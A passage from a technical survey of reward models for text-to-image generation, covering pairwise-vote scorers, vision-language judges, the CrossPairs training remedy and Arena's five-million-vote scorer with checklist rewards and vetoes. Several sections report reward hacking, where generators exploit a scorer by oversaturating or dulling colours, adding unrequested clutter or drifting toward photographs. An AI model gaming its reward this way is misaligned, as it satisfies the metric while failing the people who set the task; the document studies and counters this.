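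Fang and colleagues tested the idea on four datasets with several votes per pair. Without anchors, the model with a spread did about as well as a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels. After training on the MultiPref dataset, a 3-billion-parameter version judged 73.2% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test, correctly, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. On HelpSteer3, Bradley–Terry did better, with 79.4% against 78.7%. The learned means and spreads were strongly correlated, which suggests that the network had not separated quality from disagreement.

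Anchors raised accuracy to as much as 82.1% on MultiPref and 83.8% on HelpSteer3. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from large language models used as judges, not from the original voters. Part of the gain may come from what those models had already learned about good answers, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of fixing the spread.

The spread helped in best-of-n selection, where ranking answers by a low quantile of their score distribution, which penalises uncertain answers, gave better results than ranking by a higher quantile. In reinforcement learning, the model with a spread but no anchors and the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels both deteriorated quickly through reward hacking. Fang and colleagues don't report such deterioration for the Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels. Both tests used another reward model in place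 of human judges. For a developer who has several votes per pair but no ratings, these results favour soft labels over a learned spread.

A score can be uncertain because people disagree about the image, or because the scorer was trained on few similar images, even if everyone would agree about this one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) separates these two kinds of uncertainty in a language reward model. It treats the features of each answer as random to represent ambiguous preferences, and the weights of the final layer as random to represent what the model has not learned. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which neither is random.

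### Preferences that go in circles

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the single scale altogether in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*. Their scorer, LLaVA-Reward, can give each image a vector instead of one score. With two numbers per image, (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), the quantity that replaces the score difference is

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁,

and the logistic function turns it into a probability as before. Swapping the images changes only the sign, so the two probabilities still sum to 1. If the second number is always 1, the expression is a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model again.

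Vectors can also represent the voting cycles that a single score rules out. For example, three images could lie on a circle at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The expression is 0.87 for the first against the second, the second against the third, and the third against the first, so each image beats the next with a probability of 70%.

A vector alone doesn't measure how good an image is, so a developer can't average it over a generator's images or use it directly as a reward. Zhou and colleagues therefore also offer a version with ordinary scores. They report that vectors performed better, although they don't show that real image votes contain many cycles.

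Zhou and colleagues also added a cross-attention layer at the end of LLaVA-Reward, which lets the final summary of image and prompt draw on the original image features. The layer addresses a limit of most vision-language models, in which each position can draw only on earlier positions. The image comes before the prompt, so the network processes the image without any information from the prompt. On MJ-Bench, a benchmark for image judges, the added layer raised accuracy from 39.7% to 55.2% on safety and from 87.3% to 91.1% on visual flaws, but lowered it from 68.2% to 66.1% on agreement with the prompt.

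The comparison with CLIP-based scorers depends on whether the benchmark counts ties. With ties included, the 4.2-billion-parameter version with the extra layer beat HPS v2.1 by 66.1% to 47.3% on agreement with the prompt. With ties left out, HPS v2.1 was ahead, 70.1% to 66.2%.

### Scorers that write out a judgement

Some image scorers, like generative reward models for text, produce written explanations of their scores. UnifiedReward, which Wang and colleagues used to train FLUX.1-dev, generates a written assessment of the image that includes a score. Generating this text takes time. Methods such as ReFL and DRaFT also can't use the score, because a score written as text has no gradient to pass back to the generator.

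Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance avoided both problems in *RewardDance*. They give the model a prompt, two images and a list of criteria, and ask whether the second image is better than the first. The score is the probability that the model's next word is "yes":

r = P("yes" | image 1, image 2, prompt, instructions).

Reading the score from the probability of the model's verdict requires no new scoring head, because vision-language models already learn to predict the next word. The team also trained the model to give reasons, which they had collected from a stronger model. When the model supplies rewards to a generator, it outputs its verdict first, and the program reads the probability before any reasons appear, so the reasons can affect the score only through training. To choose the comparison image, the team generates several candidates, compares them in pairs and keeps the winner.

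Wu, Gao and colleagues built reward models with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters and found that training with the larger ones produced better image generators. Late in training, rewards also varied more from image to image with the larger reward models, which the researchers take as a sign that the generator had not settled on one high-scoring style. This variation is good evidence against that failure, but it doesn't rule out a fault that all the images share.

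In *Test-Time Reasoning Through Visual Human Preferences with VLMs and Soft Rewards*, Gambashidze, Sobolev and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model judges images more accurately when it reasons first. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write out its reasoning and then rate an image. The image's score can be either the rating the model writes or the expected rating, calculated from the probabilities of all possible ratings. If the model gives 3 a probability of 0.3, 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.1, the expected rating is 3.8, although the model would usually write 4.

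On ImageReward's test, the written ratings ranked 59.2% of pairs correctly and the expected ratings 64.9%. Much of the gain probably comes from pairs in which both images would receive the same whole-number rating. The expected ratings still did only about as well as the original ImageReward scorer, a much smaller network that ranked 65.1% correctly. On HPD v2, after training on a quarter of the data, the reasoning model reached 65.4%, far below HPS v2's 83.3%.

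### Z-Reward: copying a verdict without the reasoning

Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba had more success with written reasoning. In their *Z-Reward*, a large teacher model reasons at length before giving a verdict, and a smaller student model learns to reproduce only the verdict.

The training data are ratings rather than votes. Annotators scored each image from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, for agreement with the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Their guide had 15 to 20 example images for every score on every dimension. They also compared images for the same prompt and moved the scores apart by half a point if they could see a difference. The guide would take up more than 300,000 tokens, too many to include in a model's input each time it scores an image, so the model has to learn the standard from the ratings.

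The teacher, Qwen3.5-27B, writes its reasoning and then assigns a probability to each score. Training rewards it when the expected score is close to the annotator's and when the gap between two images matches the gap between their ratings. Jin and colleagues prefer this to the Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps pushing scores apart after the order is right. If annotators gave two images 4 and 3.5, a predicted gap of 3 would add almost no loss under Bradley–Terry but would count as a clear error here.

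The student, Qwen3.5-9B, sees the same image and prompt and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Its loss is the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to its own, much as PickScore's loss measures the divergence from a vote. The student generates one token per score, while the models that reason generate about 750. On Jin and colleagues' own test set, accuracy in ranking pairs of images was:

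| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 27B | Ratings, without reasoning | 81.4 |
| 27B | RewardDance's method | 84.3 |
| 27B teacher | Z-Reward's method, with reasoning | 89.6 |
| 9B | Ratings, without reasoning | 74.6 |
| 9B | Z-Reward's method, with its own reasoning | 84.0 |
| 9B student | Copying the 27B teacher's scores | 88.6 |

The student beat a model of the same size that did its own reasoning, so a good teacher helped more than reasoning during scoring. These figures aren't comparable with HPSv3's 76.9% because the test uses different images and averages several ratings per image.

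Jin and colleagues describe the score distribution as the model's own uncertainty about neighbouring scores. It does not record disagreement among raters, since most training images have a single rating. For the test set they collected several ratings per image, but they dropped the highest and lowest before combining the rest, and compared only the model's expected scores with the result. They therefore did not test whether a broad distribution means that people disagree about an image.

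The scores did work as a training signal. The student's output is differentiable, so the team used it to tune a generator with a method like ReFL. Professional annotators compared the tuned generator's images with the original's on 400 prompts. The share who preferred the tuned version was 41.3 percentage points larger than the share who preferred the original.

### Scoring images with an image generator

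Yang and colleagues at the Chinese retailer JD.com took the backbone for DiT-Reward from an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The generator's main network has about 8 billion parameters and must already represent what a realistic image for a prompt looks like.

To score an image, the program converts it into the generator's compressed format and mixes in 0.5% noise, because the network was trained on noisy inputs. The network processes the result with the prompt, as it would in the last stage of generation. The program takes the features from four of the network's 38 layers, averages each layer's features over the image, and passes the averages to a small scoring head. The training loss is plain Bradley–Terry.

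Yang and colleagues copied HPSv3's mix of votes, so their scorer differs from HPSv3 mainly in backbone and loss. The table shows both scorers' accuracy in percent. Yang and colleagues measured the HPSv3 figure for Pick-a-Pic.

| Scorer | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| DiT-Reward | 67.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 77.6 |
| DiT-Reward, generator frozen | 57.5 | 60.9 | 78.0 | 72.3 |

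The two full scorers perform similarly, which shows that a scorer can match HPSv3 without the uncertainty-aware loss. More surprisingly, the frozen version, with only its scoring head trained, reached 72.3% on HPDv3, nearly nine points more than the CLIP-H version that Ma and colleagues trained on the same kind of mix. It did worse than the CLIP-H version on the other three tests. Features from the middle and later layers were the most useful. As with Qwen2-VL, size mattered, and a fully trained version built on a 2.5-billion-parameter generator reached only 71.5%.

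The team then used each scorer to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Flow-GRPO, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rate the images from 1 to 10 at 18 points during training. Averaged over the run, GPT-5 rated the generator trained with DiT-Reward above the untrained one (7.41 against 7.29) and the one trained with HPSv3 slightly below it (7.18). Gemini rated both trained versions above the untrained generator, with 7.02 for DiT-Reward, 6.61 for HPSv3 and 6.53 for the untrained generator.

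DiT-Reward was better for realism, visual quality and detail. HPSv3 was slightly better for agreement with the prompt, especially late in training, perhaps because its backbone is partly a language model.

Both runs ended in reward hacking, which became visible at around step 1,020. DiT-Reward's own score kept rising after the outside ratings had peaked. With HPSv3, colours and contrast became too strong and some shapes became implausible. With DiT-Reward, colours turned dull, faces appeared that were not in the prompt, and the images drifted further from the prompt. Both scorers learned from the same mix of votes, so their backbones probably explain much of the difference between these faults.

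## What fitting to votes does to a scorer's grasp of the prompt, 2026

Before tuning on votes, a vision-language model can check an image against a description quite well. In November 2026, Su and colleagues reported that tuning such a model to predict votes damages this ability. They also found that mixing a different kind of pair into the training data repairs most of the damage, while the scorer still predicts votes just as well.

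### One image, two captions

A vote compares two images for one prompt, but Su and colleagues gave each scorer one image with two captions, one true and one false. The scorer is right if it gives the true caption the higher score, so random guessing is right half the time. The images and captions came from eight existing tests of composition (which object has which property), position and counting. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over all eight tests and for three of them individually.

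| Scorer | Average | Winoground (composition) | WhatsUp (position) | CVBench (counting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 63.8 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPS v2 | 66.3 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| CLIP, untuned | 68.2 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| ImageReward | 68.5 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| HPSv3 | 76.5 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 89.4 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

The untuned Qwen model's score is the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether the image is a good image of the caption.

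The older scorers' accuracy varies widely with the type of error in the caption. ImageReward was right 96.1% of the time when the false caption added an object or a property, but it was close to chance on position. Untuned CLIP was no better on position, so PickScore and HPS v2, which use CLIP's architecture, had little grasp of position to lose when they were fitted to votes.

Su and colleagues attribute HPSv3's 12.9-point deficit against Qwen2.5-VL-7B to tuning on votes, because they take that model to be HPSv3's backbone. But Ma and colleagues, who built HPSv3, name the older Qwen2-VL-7B as the backbone, so part of the gap may come from the difference between the two model generations.

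Su and colleagues' own tuning runs provide cleaner evidence. They tuned a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's votes alone. Its accuracy on held-out votes rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, while its average on the caption tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. Its accuracy on WhatsUp fell from 91.2% to 73.2%. The same thing happened with SmolVLM2, which is similar in size but different in design. Its caption average fell from 76.1% to 69.4%.

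However, the caption test compares scores across two prompts, and votes don't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores. Suppose tuning gives "three dogs" a higher constant than "two dogs". The scorer may then choose the wrong caption for a picture of two dogs, even if it ranks images correctly for each prompt. Some of the measured loss could come from such shifts, so the argument also needs tests that keep the prompt fixed.

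### Beauty and correctness in the same vote

Su and colleagues blame the votes. Two images for the same prompt usually differ in looks and in correctness at once, so a scorer can predict many votes from looks alone. To make this precise, they split the score into two parts:

r(x, c) = u(x) + m(x, c).

Here x is the image and c the prompt. The image part u(x) is the image's average score over many prompts, so it reflects qualities such as sharpness that don't depend on the prompt. The match part m(x, c) is whatever remains. For a vote between a winner x_w and a loser x_l, the score difference is

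r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c) = [u(x_w) − u(x_l)] + [m(x_w, c) − m(x_l, c)].

Suppose the prompt asks for two dogs. Image A is beautiful but has three dogs, and image B is plain but has two. A's image part is 3 and its match part is −0.5, while B's are 1 and 0.5. Adding the parts gives scores of 2.5 and 1.5, so the scorer predicts that A wins 73% of the votes. If 88% of people choose A, the scorer would predict the vote better by ignoring the number of dogs, because the difference of 2 between the image parts alone gives 88%. If B were both more beautiful and correct, the image part alone could still explain its win.

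Voters may not care much whether an image contains the right objects, such as the correct number of dogs. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images overall and on six separate attributes. Their overall judgement correlated strongly with every attribute except whether the image contained the right objects. One of the other attributes was whether the objects had the right positions and relations, so voters did not ignore the prompt altogether. Some annotators, such as those for HPD v2, also had instructions to favour looks.

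Winoground's original scoring rules separate the two parts of the score. Each example in *Winoground* (2022) has two images and two captions. A model earns the text score if it picks the right caption for both images, and the image score if it picks the right image for both captions. Guessing earns each of them 25% of the time. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, report these results in percent:

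| Scorer | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 23.8 | 12.5 |
| ImageReward | 42.8 | 15.3 |
| HPS v2 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| CLIP-L, untuned | 27.8 | 11.5 |

An image score well below 25% suggests that the same image often won for both captions, which happens when the image part outweighs the match part. The prompt's constant can't be the cause, because the prompt stays fixed in each of these comparisons. But CLIP-L's image score is just as low, so votes are not the only source of a strong image part. HPS v2's low text score suggests that the same caption often won for both images, so the free constants probably do affect caption tests, at least for that scorer.

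### When the prompt asks for an ugly image

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested scorers on prompts where beauty and correctness conflict. They used a language model to rewrite 300 photo captions to include things people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or blurred shapes. Image generators then made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption, and each scorer had to pick the image that better fitted the rewritten caption. A large vision-language model supplied the correct answers, which agreed closely with human ratings.

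Untuned BLIP was right 96.5% of the time and untuned CLIP 91.3%. Of the models fitted to votes, PickScore was right 85.1% of the time, ImageReward 76.2%, HPS v2.1 56.5% and HPSv3 only 38.1%. HPSv3 therefore usually preferred the attractive image that ignored the prompt. Both images share a prompt, so the constant cancels here too.

HPSv3 was the best of the vote-trained scorers in Su and colleagues' main comparison and the worst in Guo and colleagues' test. The caption test removes the image part of the score, so it measures only how well a scorer checks the content. Guo and colleagues' test also depends on how heavily the scorer weighs looks. HPSv3 seems to recognise what is in an image fairly well but to give more weight to looks. In another test, Guo and colleagues edited a happy face to look angry and asked for the angry version. HPSv3 chose the angry face 19% of the time, compared with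 96% for BLIP.

Generators trained against these scorers can pick up the same preference for looks. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against HPSv3 alone for 1,000 steps. The HPSv3 score rose by 33%, but the share of the prompt's requirements that the images met fell by about 14%, as measured by a vision-language model with a checklist. Su and colleagues also show a generator trained against HPSv3 producing a photorealistic portrait on black when the prompt asked for a flat vector logo on a white background.

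*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that scorers trained on votes tend to give higher scores to images with attractive faces. ImageReward was less affected, possibly because its annotation instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. The paper cautions that some of its edits to faces may have produced better images than others.

### Remedies that fell short

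Su and colleagues first tried to protect the backbone's abilities without changing the votes. In their standard run, they trained a new scoring head and the last nine layers of Qwen3-2B's language network, and left the image encoder frozen.

The team tried changing fewer weights, in case tuning was overwriting what the model had learned. They trained small LoRA matrices and, separately, only the last four layers. The resulting scorers kept slightly more of their visual ability but predicted votes less well, and none came close to the untuned model on the caption tests. Caption accuracy was lower early in training than later, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the loss. The cause may be the scoring head, which starts from random weights and takes time to train before it can make use of the backbone's features.

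Another remedy was to average the tuned weights with the original ones:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × original + λ × tuned.

The fully tuned model (λ = 1) still predicted votes best. On the caption tests, the merged models scored below a straight line between the original and tuned models' scores, especially when they were close to the original. All of them used the tuned model's scoring head, which may not suit a backbone close to the original.

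The most promising attempt used no new head. The team tuned the probability of "Yes" directly, with the loss

−ln logistic(P("Yes" | x_w, c) − P("Yes" | x_l, c)).

Without a new head, caption accuracy began near the untuned level and fell only slightly. This suggests that the new head causes some of the loss in the other runs, and that the backbone keeps more of its ability than their scores show. But accuracy on votes was two points lower than with a head.

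The formula may be partly responsible for the lower accuracy. It uses the difference between two probabilities, which is at most 1, so the predicted chance of a vote for either image cannot exceed 73%. If the two images have "Yes" probabilities of 0.98 and 0.95, the formula predicts a 51% chance of a vote for the first. Using the log odds of "Yes" instead would give a difference of 0.95 and a prediction of 72%. Su and colleagues don't report that version, so their result is stronger evidence against this loss than against tuning the model's "Yes" probability in general.

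### CrossPairs

The remedy that worked was to train on pairs like those in the caption test. Su and colleagues call them CrossPairs. Each has one image x, a right prompt c_w and a wrong prompt c_l, and the scorer learns from them with the same pairwise loss as from votes. The image part now appears in both scores and cancels:

r(x, c_w) − r(x, c_l) = [u(x) + m(x, c_w)] − [u(x) + m(x, c_l)] = m(x, c_w) − m(x, c_l).

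If the beautiful image with three dogs has a match part of 0.5 for "three dogs" and −0.5 for "two dogs", its scores for the two prompts differ by 1 whether its image part is 3 or 300, so the scorer can't lower its loss on this pair by judging beauty. It still needs votes to learn what people find beautiful, because CrossPairs contain no information about that.

With CrossPairs, a scorer could learn that certain captions are more often true and ignore the image. ColorSwap, one of the team's sources, prevents this by pairing each caption with one image it fits and one it doesn't.

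The team made the CrossPairs from existing datasets, so it needed no new votes or images.

| Source | How the wrong prompt differs | Pairs | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (rendered shapes) | Properties swapped between objects | 8,750 | 5.6% |
| SpatialSense (photographs) | Relation reversed, such as left for right | 9,712 | 6.2% |
| VSR (photographs) | Relation reversed | 6,664 | 4.2% |
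| TallyQA (photographs) | Count off by one | 10,318 | 6.6% |
| ColorSwap (generated images) | Colours swapped between objects | 2,000 | 1.3% |
| ImageReward's votes | Ordinary pairs, same prompt | 119,765 | 76.2% |

Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-2B on this mix for three passes. The table shows its results in percent, alongside those of the untuned model and the model trained on votes alone.

| Version of Qwen3-2B | ImageReward votes | Caption average | Winoground | WhatsUp | CVBench (relations) | CVBench (counting) |
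|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 55.3 | 85.4 | 75.9 | 91.2 | 87.3 | 60.4 |
| Votes only | 66.3 | 78.4 | 66.8 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 59.0 |
| Votes and CrossPairs | 66.3 | 85.3 | 71.6 | 92.2 | 74.5 | 71.7 |

The scorer trained with CrossPairs predicts votes as well as the one trained without them, and its caption average is almost back to the untuned level. But that average overstates the recovery, because the counting score rose well above where it started. On the six tests that don't involve counting, the average fell from 90.0% to 80.9% with votes alone and was 86.8% with CrossPairs, which recovered about two thirds of the loss. CrossPairs made the scorer worse on CVBench's questions about spatial relations.

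The added data helps even without the pairing. When the team used the same five sources as ordinary question-and-answer training alongside the votes, the caption average was 82.2%, so more than half of the improvement over votes alone came from the data itself. Pairing the prompts added about three more points and slightly improved accuracy on votes (66.3% against 65.2%).

### Tests with the prompt held fixed

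CrossPairs' better caption accuracy is unlikely to come only from setting more sensible constants for different prompts, because CrossPairs also improved results on MJ-Bench, the benchmark for image judges. The benchmark's alignment questions show two generated images for one prompt, with human labels for which image fits better. CrossPairs raised accuracy on these questions from 62.4% to 68.0%. The gains were largest for counting (66.1% to 75.0%) and position (67.1% to 75.0%), but accuracy also rose on actions, which none of the wrong prompts in the training mix targeted.

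The team also used the scorers for best-of-n selection on GenEval, the benchmark of object counts, colours and positions. With 50 images per prompt, the selected images met GenEval's requirements at these rates, in percent:

| Scorer | SD-Turbo | FLUX.1-Schnell |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and CrossPairs | 64.5 | 78.1 |
| HPSv3 | 62.4 | 75.5 |
| UnifiedReward | 62.0 | 74.5 |
| ImageReward | 61.2 | 74.9 |
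| VQAScore | 61.1 | 75.3 |
| PickScore | 60.0 | 71.6 |
| HPS v2 | 57.9 | 71.8 |
| CLIP, untuned | 57.3 | 75.7 |

The new scorer beats the next best by 2.1 points on one generator and 2.4 on the other. The paper's headline gain of 4.0% matches the average lead over all seven alternatives. CrossPairs account for only part of the new scorer's lead. The version trained on votes alone selected images almost as well, and the gap between the two versions was not consistent across generators.

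Caption accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a scorer selects images. VQAScore, introduced by Lin and colleagues, is the probability an untuned question-answering model assigns to "Yes" as the answer to whether an image shows the prompt. It averaged 79.2% on the caption tests, above HPSv3, but HPSv3 selected slightly better images for both generators. But in *GenAI-Bench* (2024), where people rated how well images matched the prompt, using VQAScore to choose among three to nine images improved the ratings two to three times as much as using PickScore, HPS v2 or ImageReward.

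CrossPairs made a much larger difference in reinforcement learning than in selection. The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on Pick-a-Pic prompts for 50 iterations. When the reward came from the scorer trained with CrossPairs, the generator's GenEval score rose to 61.5%. When it came from the scorer trained on votes alone, the score fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50. A second generator, SANA, reached about 56% with CrossPairs and did not improve without them. Training, unlike selection, can push the generator towards whatever a scorer overrates, which may explain why two scorers that select almost equally well had such different effects in training.

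GenEval measures these gains imperfectly. It checks images with an object detector, and *GenEval* (2023) reports that its results agree with human annotators 83% of the time, compared with 88% between two annotators. It has also become less reliable with age. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had rejected and judged 190 of them correct. A two-point lead in selection is therefore weak evidence, but detector errors are unlikely to explain a difference of more than 20 points after training. The scorer with CrossPairs also gave the best average result on T2I-CompBench, which uses different automatic checks for colour, position and number.

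Su and colleagues found little sign that the images became less attractive. On the LAION aesthetic predictor, the trained generators' average scores were within 0.1 of those for generators trained using the scorer without CrossPairs. That predictor is a weak substitute for human voters, and the team did not ask people to compare the generators' images or test how the share of CrossPairs should change with more votes or a larger backbone.

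## A reward model trained on five million Arena votes, 2026

Su and colleagues improved a scorer by adding a new kind of training pair to about 120,000 existing votes. In October 2026, Ban and colleagues reported fitting a scorer to about five million votes and using it to train two leading open image generators. Training on the score alone hardly improved one generator and made the other clearly worse. Both improved when the reward also included checklists written for each prompt, and members of the public preferred these versions in blind votes.

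### Where the votes come from

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by its users' votes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 under a different name. Arena Intelligence, a company formerly called LMArena, now runs it and employs Ban and several co-authors. A user types a prompt, sees images from two unnamed generators, and either picks one or votes that the images are equally good or equally bad. The site reveals the generators' names after the vote.

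According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the user cast it before seeing the generators' names, and the site draws two new generators after each vote. Drawing a new pair avoids the long runs of votes on one strong image that occur in Pick-a-Pic. Arena's voters are unpaid and, like Pick-a-Pic's, judge images generated from prompts they wrote.

These prompts lean towards photographs. Arena analysed more than 4 million image prompts and found that about 43% asked for photorealistic or cinematic images and about 15% were unusable, such as requests for a CV or a video. When it removed the votes on the unusable prompts, strong generators gained points and weak ones lost them. Votes on such prompts are close to random, so they bring the generators' scores closer together.

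Ban and colleagues likewise removed careless voters and poor prompts before training. That left about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators, cast between 16 April 2025 and 7 June 2026. HPSv3's training mix, by comparison, had about 1.5 million pairs.

### Nearly the language-model recipe

The scorer's backbone is Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters. Each example is formatted as a chat, with the prompt as the user's message and the image as the reply. One new linear layer maps the network's features at the end of the reply to the score. The loss is plain Bradley–Terry, with no learned spread. Training makes a single pass over the votes, in roughly 5,000 updates of about 1,000 pairs each.

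This is almost how Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT's reward model in 2022, except that the reply is now an image.

The recipe's one addition for images is to randomly change each image's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5%, shift its hue slightly and add faint noise during training. This should make the scorer less sensitive to small colour differences, which generators can easily exploit. Ban and colleagues report no run without these changes, so it is unclear how much they help.

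The plain loss does not account for ties. Arena says that its reward models in general need to model ties explicitly, because a tie can mean that both answers are strong or both are weak.

### How the score changes the generator

Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, which has 32 billion parameters, and Ideogram 4, which has 9.3 billion and was then the highest-ranked open generator on Arena. They used a method called DiffusionNFT, which doesn't need the probability of an image. At each step, the generator makes 24 images for each of 48 prompts. The program adds noise to these images, as in ordinary diffusion training, and gives each image a weight w between 0 and 1 that depends on its reward. With the settings used here, the loss is

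L = w‖v − t‖² + (1 − w)‖(2v_old − v) − t‖².

Here t is the correct direction for removing the noise, v is the current generator's prediction and v_old is the prediction of the version that made the image. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best prediction:

v = v_old + (2w − 1)(t − v_old).

An image with an average reward has w = 0.5, which leaves the prediction unchanged. With w = 0.6, the best prediction lies a fifth of the way from the old one towards the image, and with w = 0.4 it lies equally far in the opposite direction.

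The weight depends on how far an image's reward is from the mean for its prompt, divided by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch. Images in a group with nearly equal rewards therefore get weights close to 0.5, which avoids the full-sized updates from near-ties that Wang and colleagues criticised in GRPO.

### What more votes bought

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash measured progress by comparing the trained generator's images with the original's on 1,000 Arena prompts. It judged each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as half a win if the verdict changed with the order. Its instructions came from *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2) by Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), a benchmark that contains 1,000 expert-annotated pairs for image generation.

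Ban and colleagues saved the scorer at several points during its single pass over the votes and trained FLUX.2-dev against each version:

| Votes the scorer had learned from | Trained generator's win rate over the original |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The win rate rose with the number of votes, but most of the gain came early. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 votes added 7 points. The last elevenfold increase added about 3, and the final win rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

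The early versions had also trained for less time. The scorer with 10,000 votes had gone through only about ten updates, so its new layer was barely trained. Several passes over the same votes might have produced a better scorer. All four runs used the checklist rewards, so the table doesn't show the effect of the votes alone.

### Training on the preference score alone

When the preference score was the only reward, FLUX.2-dev won 50.7% of comparisons with its original version after training against the Arena scorer and 46.1% after training against PickScore. These figures are for the best of five versions saved during each run. Ideogram 4 did much worse, winning 26.6% with the Arena scorer and 33.4% with PickScore, even though its runs also rewarded correct lettering. Ban and colleagues added that reward because training had damaged the model's ability to render text.

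The judge also recorded which image followed the prompt better. FLUX.2-dev's win rate on prompt following fell below 50% with both scorers and kept falling as training continued, even as the visual quality of its images stayed level or improved with the Arena scorer. The generator added generic decoration and left out things specified in the prompt. The Arena scorer still led to the over-optimisation seen with earlier scorers, despite its five million training votes and much larger backbone.

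Combining several scorers doesn't solve the problem either. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against a mixture of PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. The tuned model won 38.2% of comparisons with the untuned one, down from 52.2% when trained with PickScore alone. They suggest that the four scorers share a bias towards visual appeal, which the mixture amplifies.

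Arena's voters may share some of this bias. The same paper tested 11 commercial generators on 310 prompts averaging about 430 words, and checked how many of each prompt's requirements the images met. Recraft V4 came fourth on this test but only 29th on Arena's public leaderboard. Hunyuan Image 3.0 was 15th on the leaderboard but second to last on the test. The two orders still had a rank correlation of about 0.65 across the 11 generators, so voters do reward correct images to some extent.

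### Checklists, gates and vetoes

Ban and colleagues kept the preference score and added a reward for following the prompt. Before training, a language model splits each prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average. A vision-language model then answers them for each image, and the added reward is the share of "yes" answers.

Some questions depend on others. The checklist for one prompt, a colouring page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys, has 16 questions. If the image has no skulls, the program also marks "Are the skulls tiny?" and "Are the skulls part of the mandala?" as failed without asking them. An otherwise perfect image scores 13/16, or 0.81. In the earlier experiments with Stable Diffusion, a generator trained without these dependencies won 45.8% of comparisons against one trained with them.

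The checklist created a problem because a generator can make requested things easier to recognise by adding clutter. For a prompt about toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the trained generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. A second checklist therefore penalises things the prompt didn't ask for.

This penalty would be unfair for a loose prompt such as "cat in red moccasins", which leaves the setting open. A language model therefore labels each prompt in advance, and a gate applies the penalty only to strict prompts, such as one for a pixel-art spaceship with no background. On 400 prompts, people agreed with the labels 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict. With the Arena scorer, the gate raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2%.

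Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of the generator trained with both checklists. Two faults recurred. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, such as meaningless letters on a napkin, and it made illustrations look like photographs. For example, when a prompt named the storybook style of Elsa Beskow, the original generator kept the style, but the trained one produced something close to a photograph. The large share of photographic prompts on Arena may have contributed to the shift toward photographs.

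The remedy was a detector for each fault. The text detector checks a single image, while the style detector compares it with the original generator's image for the same prompt. A detector applies only where its fault would go against the prompt, so a request for a photograph doesn't trigger the style detector. If z is the image's preference score after normalisation, the score used in training is

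z − v · max(z, 0),

where v is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A faulty image with a score of 1.5 drops to 0, and one with −0.5 stays at −0.5. The veto is one-sided because an image without faults earns nothing extra. When Ban and colleagues instead added a bonus for passing the detectors, the win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto. A bonus gives the generator a new score to exploit, while a veto only removes the gain from a known trick.

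The final reward is the sum of the preference score and the two checklist scores, with equal weights. The program normalises each score first, since otherwise the one with the widest spread would dominate the sum. The table shows FLUX.2-dev's win rates over its original version in percent, according to two AI judges.

| Rewards in training | Gemini, Arena scorer | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena scorer | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
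|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 50.7 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
| Plus prompt checklist | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| Plus gated penalty for additions | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| Plus vetoes | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 62.3 |

The prompt checklist isn't enough alone. A generator trained only on that checklist won about 37% of comparisons with either judge.

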